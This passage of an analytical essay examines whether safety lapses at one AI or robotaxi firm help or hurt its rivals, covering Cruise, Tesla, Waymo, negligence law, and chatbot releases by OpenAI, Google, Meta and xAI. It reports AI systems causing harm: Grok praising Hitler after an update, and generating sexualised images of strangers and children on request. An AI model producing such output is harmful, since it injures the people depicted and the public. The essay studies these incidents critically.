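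The evidence that rivals gained from weakened safety norms is weak for the period after Cruise's crash and somewhat stronger for the period before it. Cruise was the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and Waymo got permission to do the same there 14 months later. Cruise's service may have made driverless taxis more familiar to officials and the public. But Waymo had sold driverless rides in Arizona since 2020 and was seeking California's permission independently, so the timing alone doesn't show that it needed Cruise to go first.

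Cruise's crash didn't make the rules looser either. In 2024, California passed a law that lets police issue notices to a company when its driverless cars break traffic rules, starting in July 2026. The federal government eased its crash-reporting requirements in 2025, but it said this would cut red tape and help the country compete with China. A new administration's different priorities explain that change better than any growing tolerance of crashes like Cruise's.

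### Can one crash damage the whole industry?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, has warned that a severe accident at one company could do dramatic harm to the entire industry. He argues that if companies don't explain how they keep their tests safe, outsiders can't tell which ones are careful, and an accident at a careless firm will reduce trust in all of them. His argument resembles Tirole's account of collective reputation.

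Koopman and the law professor William Widen made a broader version of the argument less than a month before the Cruise crash. In *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology*, published in Jurist, they compared the industry with the early American railroads, which were popular until they resisted safety measures such as the air brake and investigated their accidents in secret, leading to public distrust and heavy regulation. They saw the same tendencies in the industry's exaggerated safety claims and its lobbying to stop cities from regulating robotaxis. They accepted that not all companies behaved alike, but thought the overall trend was clear.

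Some of the blame for Cruise's crash spread to its rivals. On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, praised the DMV and renewed the city's call for the CPUC to reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). A reversal would have affected Waymo too. Claims Journal (2024) described Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, as under heavy scrutiny over their own crashes. In *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, Testa, Ciacci and colleagues studied the public's replies to Cruise's posts on the social network X and found concerns about trust, transparency and security that could apply to any maker of driverless cars.

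Waymo's growth is strong evidence against the strongest form of Koopman's warning. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in Waymo's most important market, and Cruise misled the authorities about it. Yet within 18 months of the crash, Waymo was carrying about 25 times as many passengers as it had in May 2023. Under the payoff rule, Waymo's share of the penalty would be close to zero. Waymo might have grown even faster without the scandal, but the scandal clearly didn't cripple it.

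The warning applies better to companies that outsiders know less about. By 2023, California issued permits to each company separately and federal rules required each one to report its crashes, so regulators could compare Waymo with Cruise, which is much of what Koopman had been asking for. In 2018 regulators had far less information, and companies with no part in Uber's crash stopped testing. A small start-up with few miles on the road would still find it hard to prove that it was different from a reckless rival.

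The Cruise crash could also have been worse, since the woman its car dragged lived. Widen and Koopman thought that public trust had survived San Francisco's earlier robotaxi incidents because nobody had died. Herzberg's death, however, came just before a ten-point rise in fear of self-driving cars in general. Waymo has much more to lose from such a rise now than it did in 2018, because its business now depends on people being willing to ride in its cars.

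## Tesla and Waymo: who lowers expectations and who benefits

With Cruise gone, Waymo's most visible American rival is Tesla. Tesla has sold automation to millions of drivers who remain responsible for what their cars do, while Waymo runs its own robotaxis and is responsible for how they drive. If Tesla is getting people used to cars that make mistakes, Waymo may be benefiting. But Tesla's crashes could also make people afraid of all driverless cars.

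### Two ways of selling automated driving

Tesla's main automated product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance that customers use in their own cars. Despite the name, the driver is responsible for the car's speed and control at all times under the owner's manual. According to *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, Waymo accepts legal responsibility for its driving system everywhere it operates, including Austin and Atlanta, where Uber manages the cars.

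Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a human monitor in the front passenger seat. By August 2026 the fleet seemed to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-door car with no steering wheel or pedals.

Waymo's robotaxi service is still much larger than Tesla's. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities where the public could use it. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put the fleet at 4,000 cars, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. Kothari relies on a crowd-sourced count for Tesla in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The weekly mileages below come from Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over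 Waymo*.

| | Waymo | Tesla's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | about 4,000 (October 2026) | more than 1,300 (December 2026) |
| Where | 14 cities (September 2026) | mostly Texas and Florida |
| Driverless miles per week | 3.9 million (average, April to June 2026) | 558,000 (best week up to mid-October 2026) |
| Total miles | 271 million without a human driver (to June 2026) | 10 million, possibly including supervised miles (December 2026) |

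Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Tesla had just driven 438,000 miles in Austin in a week, compared with Waymo's average of 406,000. Lambert points out that the Waymo figure was about four months old, and that Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla nationally.

Tesla is the reckless firm in this comparison because it sells customers a system called Full Self-Driving that they must watch constantly, and it withholds details of its robotaxi crashes that other large operators publish. The case for calling its robotaxi service reckless is weaker, since Tesla kept human monitors in its Austin cars for most of the first year and Waymo has also had several recalls.

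### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

Waymo has much stronger evidence of safety than Tesla. In March 2026 it reported 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same cities, across 170.7 million miles. By September its figure for serious crashes was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo calculated those figures itself, but an independent study also favoured it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, across about 50 million Waymo miles.

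The best-known figure for Tesla looks far worse than Waymo's. Changing Lanes counts 15 robotaxi crashes in federal records up to mid-March 2026, over about 800,000 paid miles. That is about 19 per million miles, roughly four times the minor-collision rate that Tesla gives for human drivers. The ratio of 19 to Waymo's 1.28 means very little, though it makes Tesla's robotaxis seem 15 times as crash-prone.

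Robotaxi and human crash rates are hard to compare, partly because robotaxi companies must report many minor collisions that a human driver would never mention to the police. TechSpot cites one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for American drivers, or about one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes, which raises the human rate from 2 per million miles to 5. Tesla also redacts its descriptions of robotaxi crashes, so outsiders can't tell which were serious or who was at fault.

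The cars also drove under different conditions. Tesla's early robotaxis carried human monitors who could prevent a crash, so their record reflects both the software and the monitor. Waymo's figures cover only miles without a human driver. Waymo compares itself with people driving in the same cities, whereas Tesla bases its human baseline for supervised FSD on national crash data. The choice of baseline matters because city streets and motorways produce different kinds of crash.

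Tesla's sample is also small, and its 15 crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 31 per million miles. The company's more flattering numbers also rest on too few miles. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports a claim from summer 2026 about cars without monitors. At one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, an average human driver would have a 47% chance of covering that distance without one. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that Tesla's total without monitors reached a million miles only in early September.

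Even Waymo has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of death rates. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. A difference of one or two could easily be luck.

Federal investigators have taken an interest in both companies.

| Opened or upgraded | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
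| October 2025 | Tesla | Traffic violations by cars using FSD (2.9 million cars) |
| January 2026 | Waymo | A robotaxi that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica |
| March 2026 | Tesla | FSD in poor visibility, now one step short of a recall demand |
| September 2026 | Tesla | Whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards |
| October 2026 | Tesla | A petition alleging that its robotaxis speed in school zones |
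| November 2026 | Waymo | Robotaxis passing stopped school buses after a recall meant to prevent it |

The October 2026 entry is only an allegation so far. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency had yet to decide whether to grant the petition. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths involving Tesla's customer cars. A federal report that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash, and redactions again limit what the public can learn.

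### Has Tesla made the rules easier for Waymo?

Waymo can get an erosion gain only if Tesla first lowers what people expect of automated cars, which is plausible. Millions of people own or have ridden in a Tesla that can steer itself and sometimes needs correcting, so a robotaxi that hesitates at a junction may seem ordinary to them. But Waymo's cars have been on public roads for years too, and people could just as well be growing more tolerant from watching those.

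The order of events doesn't support the argument either. Uber waited for its rival to go first in ride-hailing, but Waymo was selling driverless rides in Arizona years before Tesla had a robotaxi, and it was already carrying passengers in Austin when Tesla launched there.

In December 2024, Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to scrap a federal crash-reporting requirement that Tesla opposed. Musk had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump. The new administration kept the requirement but weakened it from June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a car was towed away. They can also leave out driverless-car crashes with property damage of $1,000 or less if nothing more serious happened.

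Tesla benefits most from the first change because it files most of the reports on driver assistance. Waymo can use the second change, but it has less to gain from secrecy than Tesla does. Waymo publishes its own safety data every quarter, and a strong record helps a company more when outsiders can see it.

The government also made it easier to put cars without manual controls on the road. Many federal safety standards assume that a human will drive, so a car without a steering wheel or mirrors may need an exemption. A manufacturer can normally get one for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, and applications have taken years. In 2025 the Department of Transportation promised decisions within months. It also opened a faster programme, previously limited to imported test vehicles, to cars built in America. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel, was the first company to benefit.

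Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so the exemptions did little for it at first. Even so, Waymo wanted much the same policy as Tesla. It belongs to an industry association that had long lobbied for faster exemptions, and in February 2026 executives from both companies urged a Senate committee to pass national rules for self-driving cars.

The Cybercab comes closer to the pattern of a reckless firm testing a rule for everyone else. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable federal standard and began commercial service on 3 September 2026, without waiting for an exemption. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announced an inquiry the same day. The agency is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car.

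If the agency accepts Tesla's reasoning, competitors could build similar cars without an exemption, which is limited to 2,500 cars a year. Waymo would then have an erosion gain if it removed the controls from its own cars, and Tesla would have taken the legal risk, much as Sidecar and Lyft did for Uber. If the agency rejects the reasoning, Tesla will have about 1,000 cars that it may not be able to use.

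### How a careless industry could lower the legal standard

A reckless firm can also change what courts expect of its rivals. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and judges and juries treat industry custom as evidence of what is reasonable. If most robotaxi companies relied on cameras alone, a company accused of negligence for leaving out lidar, which measures distances with lasers, could reply that few companies used it.

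The leading American case on this argument is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter. These two had no working receivers. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, but Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs should have had them. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what care the law requires.

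Hand later put his approach to negligence into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. As an invented example, suppose an extra sensor costs $5,000 per car and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would do $10 million of damage. The sensor prevents an expected loss of $10,000, so a company that leaves it out is negligent by this formula, even if all its competitors do the same.

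Custom still matters because a jury rarely knows the values of B, P and L. When nobody in an industry uses a precaution, a defendant can argue that it must be ineffective or too expensive. A lax industry can therefore lower the standard in practice, although under *The T.J. Hooper* it can't set the standard outright.

That argument is harder to make when even one firm is careful. The tugs that received the warnings in 1928 showed that radios were practical, and a lawyer suing Tesla can point to Waymo's 4,000 robotaxis as similar evidence for lidar. Waymo would get little legal protection from Tesla's practices unless it cut its own precautions to match. Its newer cars carry 13 cameras instead of 29, but they still have lidar and radar. Few cases about driverless cars have reached a verdict, so the effect of industry custom on them is still mostly conjecture.

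### The Benavides verdict

The clearest recent test of who bears Tesla's risks involved Autopilot, its older driver assistance system. In 2019 George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when the car ran a flashing red light and a stop sign at about 60 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

On 1 August 2025, a jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $42.5 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. On 19 February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's attempts to overturn the verdict.

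McGee's larger share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two thirds but didn't reduce the punitive damages, which made up more than four fifths of the company's bill. Changing Lanes attributes the verdict partly to product names that suggest a car needs no help from its driver. Tesla could tell customers that they were responsible, but that didn't guarantee a jury would place all the blame on them.

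Waymo was liable for none of the $243 million, so its share of the penalty, s in the payoff rule, was zero. A court has to ask who made the product that caused the injury, so it separates companies far more strictly than participants did in the experiments on blaming AI. The verdict could still hurt other companies indirectly, for instance if insurers became more nervous about automated driving, but Waymo shows no obvious sign of damage. It was operating in six metropolitan areas in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and in 14 cities by September.

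The verdict is also evidence that safety norms have not eroded, at least in court. The jury punished Tesla severely even though Autopilot had been on sale for about a decade and its crashes had been in the news for years. But this was only one jury, and the next may be more forgiving.

### Waymo's attempt to look different

Waymo has deliberately distinguished itself from Tesla. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which it published in August 2026, calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit". According to Waymo, supervised driving can't replace experience without a human in the car, because people may smooth over the situations that would expose a system's weaknesses. Waymo also insists that cameras need support from lidar and radar. It warns against relying on a single neural network that turns camera images directly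 into steering commands, and describes a separate system that checks each of the car's planned movements.

The post never names Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, identifies it as the target. Tesla is trying to reach full autonomy in the way the post describes, using cameras and data from its customers' cars. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the robotaxis' record shows cameras are enough. The companies disagree partly about whether Tesla's enormous supervised mileage is a good substitute for Waymo's smaller driverless mileage, and neither company's crash data can settle that yet.

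Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that the company wanted to counter the idea of a shortcut to self-driving because public trust in the industry was at stake (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). That is roughly what a firm worried about blame spillover would say. Axios adds that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt favour a company with years of testing. Waymo may well believe that its methods are safer, and it would also profit if regulators required them.

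Accepting liability is probably a more convincing way for a company to stand out than publishing a blog post. Liability costs a company more if its cars crash more, so a firm with a dangerous product has a reason to refuse it. Changing Lanes proposes that states refuse permits to companies that won't accept full liability for their systems. In Tirole's terms, this would give outsiders better evidence about each firm. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor made the main argument against such a rule in 2012, warning that strict liability for manufacturers could make smaller companies uninsurable and protect incumbents.

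Outsiders also have to check exactly what a company has promised. Mercedes-Benz won praise in 2022 for appearing to accept responsibility when its Drive Pilot system was in control. The safety engineer Philip Koopman later pointed out that the company had promised only to cover product defects, for which the law already held it liable.

Texas could have made this contrast matter more by requiring permit holders to accept liability, but its new permit system, which took full effect in May 2026, did not require this. Tesla was still expanding in Austin in December, so any advantage Waymo gets there from accepting responsibility has to come from customers and investors.

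### Do Tesla's crashes hurt Waymo?

AAA's surveys provide the best evidence that they might. The share of American drivers who were afraid of self-driving cars jumped from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, then slipped to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The Cruise crash can't explain the jump, because it happened months later. AAA suggested that people were reacting to well-publicised crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the technology already in their cars. That technology is driver assistance, and Tesla's system was the most famous.

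In the same 2023 survey, 22% of respondents expected driver assistance systems with names such as Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. People who confuse driver assistance with self-driving in this way have no reason to treat an Autopilot crash as irrelevant to Waymo. However, AAA did not test its explanation for the rise in fear, and a one-year increase could have several causes.

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman blames falling trust on Cruise's conduct and on a "constant drumbeat" of hype, crashes and investigations at Tesla. He expects the public to ignore average crash rates and judge each bad crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves. Cruise's robotaxi might have passed that test for the first impact, but not for dragging the pedestrian, which no reasonable human driver would have done.

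If Koopman is right, Waymo's statistics offer it limited protection. A company could prevent many ordinary crashes and still lose the public's trust over a single bizarre one, even a competitor's. Fortune also mentions evidence that people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers. But in AAA's surveys, fear fell by seven points between 2023 and 2025, despite Cruise's crash in between, and the share of drivers who said they would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% in the final year. The 2025 survey came before Tesla's first robotaxi ride, so it can't show how that service has affected trust.

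Local politics provides less evidence of spillover than one might expect. Boston councillors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every self-driving car, and in February 2026 New York's governor dropped a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City. Opposition in both places had much to do with drivers' jobs, which Waymo threatens at least as much as Tesla does. In San Francisco, a supervisor called for voters to have a say over robotaxis after a Waymo car killed a popular neighbourhood cat.

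Waymo has also created many of its own problems with regulators. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they might pass stopped school buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the new federal inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

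In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Regulators were responding to what Waymo's own cars had done, so this was not blame spillover from Tesla. If anything, a parent who reads about robotaxis and school buses may trust Tesla's cars less because of Waymo.

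### Which effects the evidence supports

Blame spillover has the most support of the three effects, although the evidence concerns opinions rather than lost business. The jump in AAA's 2023 survey is consistent with laboratory experiments in which people blamed one AI for another's failure. Any harm to Waymo has been too small to stop its growth. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, its busiest month there yet.

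Waymo may be benefiting from the contrast with Tesla, and is clearly trying to, but nobody has shown how many customers or permits it has won because Tesla looks worse. Austin offers the most direct comparison, since both companies serve the city. Tesla's weekly driverless mileage there grew by 30% in a single week in October, which is some evidence that riders don't strongly prefer the company with the better safety record. But mileage is a poor measure of demand, because nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California are without a passenger, and Tesla's may include many empty miles too. Data on fares, waiting times and passengers who have tried both services would be much more informative.

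It is still conjecture that Waymo gains when Tesla weakens safety norms. The new federal rules helped Tesla and Zoox more than Waymo, a jury punished Tesla heavily even though Autopilot had been familiar for years, and Waymo has not visibly dropped a precaution because Tesla operated without it. The Cybercab inquiry could change this. If regulators let Tesla keep selling rides in a car with no manual controls and Waymo then builds such a car, Waymo will have gained from a risk that Tesla took.

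## Chatbot releases: ChatGPT and Google, Grok and its rivals

Unlike Waymo, Google visibly relaxed its precautions after a smaller rival, OpenAI, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's leaders have since spoken fairly openly about why they had held back. The public soon forgave ChatGPT's mistakes. People were much less forgiving in early 2026, when users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs.

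### Similar faults, different receptions

These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible sentences. They often state falsehoods confidently, which is known as hallucination, and they can repeat the prejudices in the text they learned from. Big companies had reason to be nervous about these faults. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay in less than a day, after users got it to endorse Hitler.

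Meta, which owns Facebook, was cautious at first. Its chatbot BlenderBot, released in August 2022, changed the subject if someone asked about religion, and it attracted little interest. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Meta's next attempt, Galactica, was trained on 48 million scientific papers and was supposed to summarise research and write articles. People soon found that it invented facts and sometimes produced offensive text.

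| Chatbot | Public release | How the company presented it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (Meta) | August 2022 | A chatbot with strict limits | Meta kept it online despite racist comments |
| Galactica (Meta) | 15 November 2022 | An assistant for scientists | Meta withdrew it within three days |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | A preview, with warnings about errors | It had a million users within five days |
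| Bard (Google) | March 2023 | An "experiment" | Google kept it and later renamed it Gemini |

ChatGPT made things up too, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* points out. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. She had an obvious reason to defend Galactica, but her explanation for the outcry is plausible. She said people expected a finished product they could use to write their papers.

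OpenAI promised less for ChatGPT than Meta had for Galactica. OpenAI admitted in its announcement that ChatGPT gave wrong answers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned people not to rely on it for anything important. The public may therefore have applied much the same standard to both chatbots and found that only Galactica fell short of what its maker had promised. The two weeks between the releases were also too short for expectations to fall much. If norms eroded, they did so after ChatGPT came out, as millions of people got used to a useful tool that was sometimes wrong.

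A company's past also mattered. One Google employee told The Washington Post, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" than the big companies and could get away with more for now.

### Why Google waited

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, which it had let a small number of people try in a restricted form. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was moving "more conservatively". According to Newsio (2022), which carried CNBC's report of the meeting, Dean also thought the technology wasn't ready for a broad release. As an example of what such models make up, he mentioned the claim that elephants lay the largest eggs.

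Google's leaders have since given a similar account. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the chatbot had not reached a level where people "would've been okay with Google putting out that product" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that Google had not fully trained the internal version on human feedback, the main way of teaching a chatbot to avoid harmful answers, and that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic". Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience at Stanford, "We were too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner, 2025, *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*).

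Executives have an interest in attributing a missed opportunity to high standards in hindsight, but Dean had given much the same reason at the time. Google also had commercial reasons for caution. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if that answer did harm. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out after a dispute over a critical paper, argued that the company had simply lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. Google acted as the careful firm, whichever motive mattered most.

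Calling OpenAI the reckless firm also needs some qualification. It took the greater risk by releasing ChatGPT to everyone, but it had trained its models on human feedback for longer than Google had, so ChatGPT may well have been safer to talk to than the version of LaMDA that Pichai saw.

### How Google changed its standards

Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, according to a presentation seen by the *New York Times*. A fast-track process called the Green Lane would push fairness and ethics reviewers to approve products more quickly, and development teams would get ways to review their own work.

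In the presentation, Google prioritized accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation for a chatbot in its search engine. For other products, the company had "a lower bar" and would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output instead of preventing it, according to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023), a reprint of the newspaper's first report.

Although OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had set off the code red at Google, Altman criticised Google's response on Twitter. He wrote that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", called the change disappointing, and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

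*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. It reports that Google scored products on their readiness for release in several categories. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, told colleagues that a product might not need to score 99% on fairness, and that 80% or 85% could be enough. Products still had to score 100% on child safety.

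Staff who tested Google's new chatbot, Bard, before its release reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have caused a crash. One wrote that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Some of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

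On 8 February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value after an advertisement showed Google's chatbot, Bard, giving a wrong answer. Bard had credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. But *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* also mentions a disappointing company event and fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Investors would have sold whether they feared that Google was too slow or too careless, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the wrong answer.

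Microsoft had demonstrated its own chatbot the day before. That demonstration also contained factual errors, but hardly anyone noticed for about a week, and Microsoft's shares did not fall as sharply.

### Did Google gain from OpenAI's release?

There is some evidence of an erosion gain. The employees who spoke to Bloomberg said Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. Google had kept its previous chatbot away from most of the public, but it then released one that some of its reviewers considered unready. NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too* quotes Pichai as saying that ChatGPT's launch excited him because he "knew the window had shifted".

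By the phrase, he may have meant that people would now accept an imperfect chatbot from Google, or only that there was finally a large market for something Google had spent years developing. Google learned about both from ChatGPT's success. It learned much less about safety, since its own researchers already knew that such models invented facts. Its lower standards therefore look more like a response to weaker expectations and stronger competition than to new evidence that chatbots were safe.

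The evidence for a race is stronger. Google's search business brought in $149 billion, and many people thought ChatGPT might replace it. Pichai has said that in a different world Google would probably have released its chatbot a few months later. Like any firm in a race, Google would surely have preferred its rival to wait.

OpenAI also had the kind of first-mover advantage that Choi and colleagues describe, because early users supply data. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Washington Post that OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that two years of feedback from users of its models had given it a real advantage.

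So ChatGPT's release harmed Google at first, and weaker expectations then made it easier for Google to catch up. Google added AI-written answers to its search results, and the answers became notorious for telling people to eat rocks and put glue in their food. In 2022 Dean had considered such errors a reason to wait, but this time Google kept the feature and improved it. Google's chatbot, by then called Gemini, had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, and that December Altman declared his own code red.

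Google's recovery is weak evidence of a large erosion gain. Brin credits the company's long investment in research, chips and data centres, which would have helped regardless of what the public expected. Some of Google's earlier caution may also have been wasteful. Big Technology quotes a Google employee who said that many reviews in the search division "just didn't happen anymore", but also reports that Google made fewer mistakes as it sped up. Better models could explain the improvement, or Google may have dropped checks that hadn't been catching much.

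Meta reacted differently from Google at first. When it released its Llama model in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access. LeCun explained that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a model, Galactica, available to everyone. Someone leaked Llama online within a week, and Meta offered a commercial version that July. For a few months, though, Meta's bad experience with Galactica seems to have influenced it more than ChatGPT's success did.

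### Grok's antisemitic posts and missing safety report

Grok answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and switched the account off for a time. On 12 July the company apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The update included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

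The scandal did little visible damage to xAI's business. On 14 July, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. It did not publish a system card, the report in which AI companies usually describe a new model's safety tests. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was completely irresponsible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless and a break with the practice of other major developers. xAI published a safety report in August.

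Both critics worked for competitors, so they had something to gain from the contrast, as Barak acknowledged. Marks also conceded that the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems. In March 2025 Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before any safety report, and in April OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that the model wasn't advanced enough to need it. Grok 4 came later, so it can't have caused either decision. If anything, these lapses by more careful companies had already weakened the norm that xAI then ignored.

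### The sexualised images of early 2026

In late December 2025, X users discovered they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Grok posted the altered image publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of the year, according to Computer Weekly. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom presented as women.

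The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based the estimate on a sample of Grok's images, so the true number could be higher or lower.

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, California's attorney general began an investigation, and the European Commission did the same later that month. X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. It also announced that it would block such images where they were illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Ofcom welcomed X's changes but continued its investigation.

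Punishment came much more slowly than the investigations. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, confirmed that the regulator had not yet issued any notice that X or xAI had broken the law over such images. The problem also continued after X's promises. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on Grok's platform in June. As late as December, Vergnolle was asking whether European regulators could enforce the law even in a case involving the sexual abuse of children.

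### Did rivals loosen their rules?

OpenAI relaxed several content rules in 2025. In March it began allowing images of public figures, and of hateful symbols in educational or neutral contexts. It said it wanted to prevent real harm instead of refusing whole categories of request. In October Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults, a change the company later postponed. He said OpenAI had new tools to protect users with mental health problems and wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

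xAI had moved earlier in both areas. Its image generator already had unusually few restrictions, and in July 2025 it had launched a flirtatious animated companion called Ani. It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI was following, but OpenAI did not give xAI's conduct as its reason in either case. Two months before the erotica announcement, Altman had even used the contrast, telling an interviewer that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. Competition may have influenced the later decision, but the order of events doesn't establish that. The written policies that do mention competitors concern far more dangerous capabilities than erotica.

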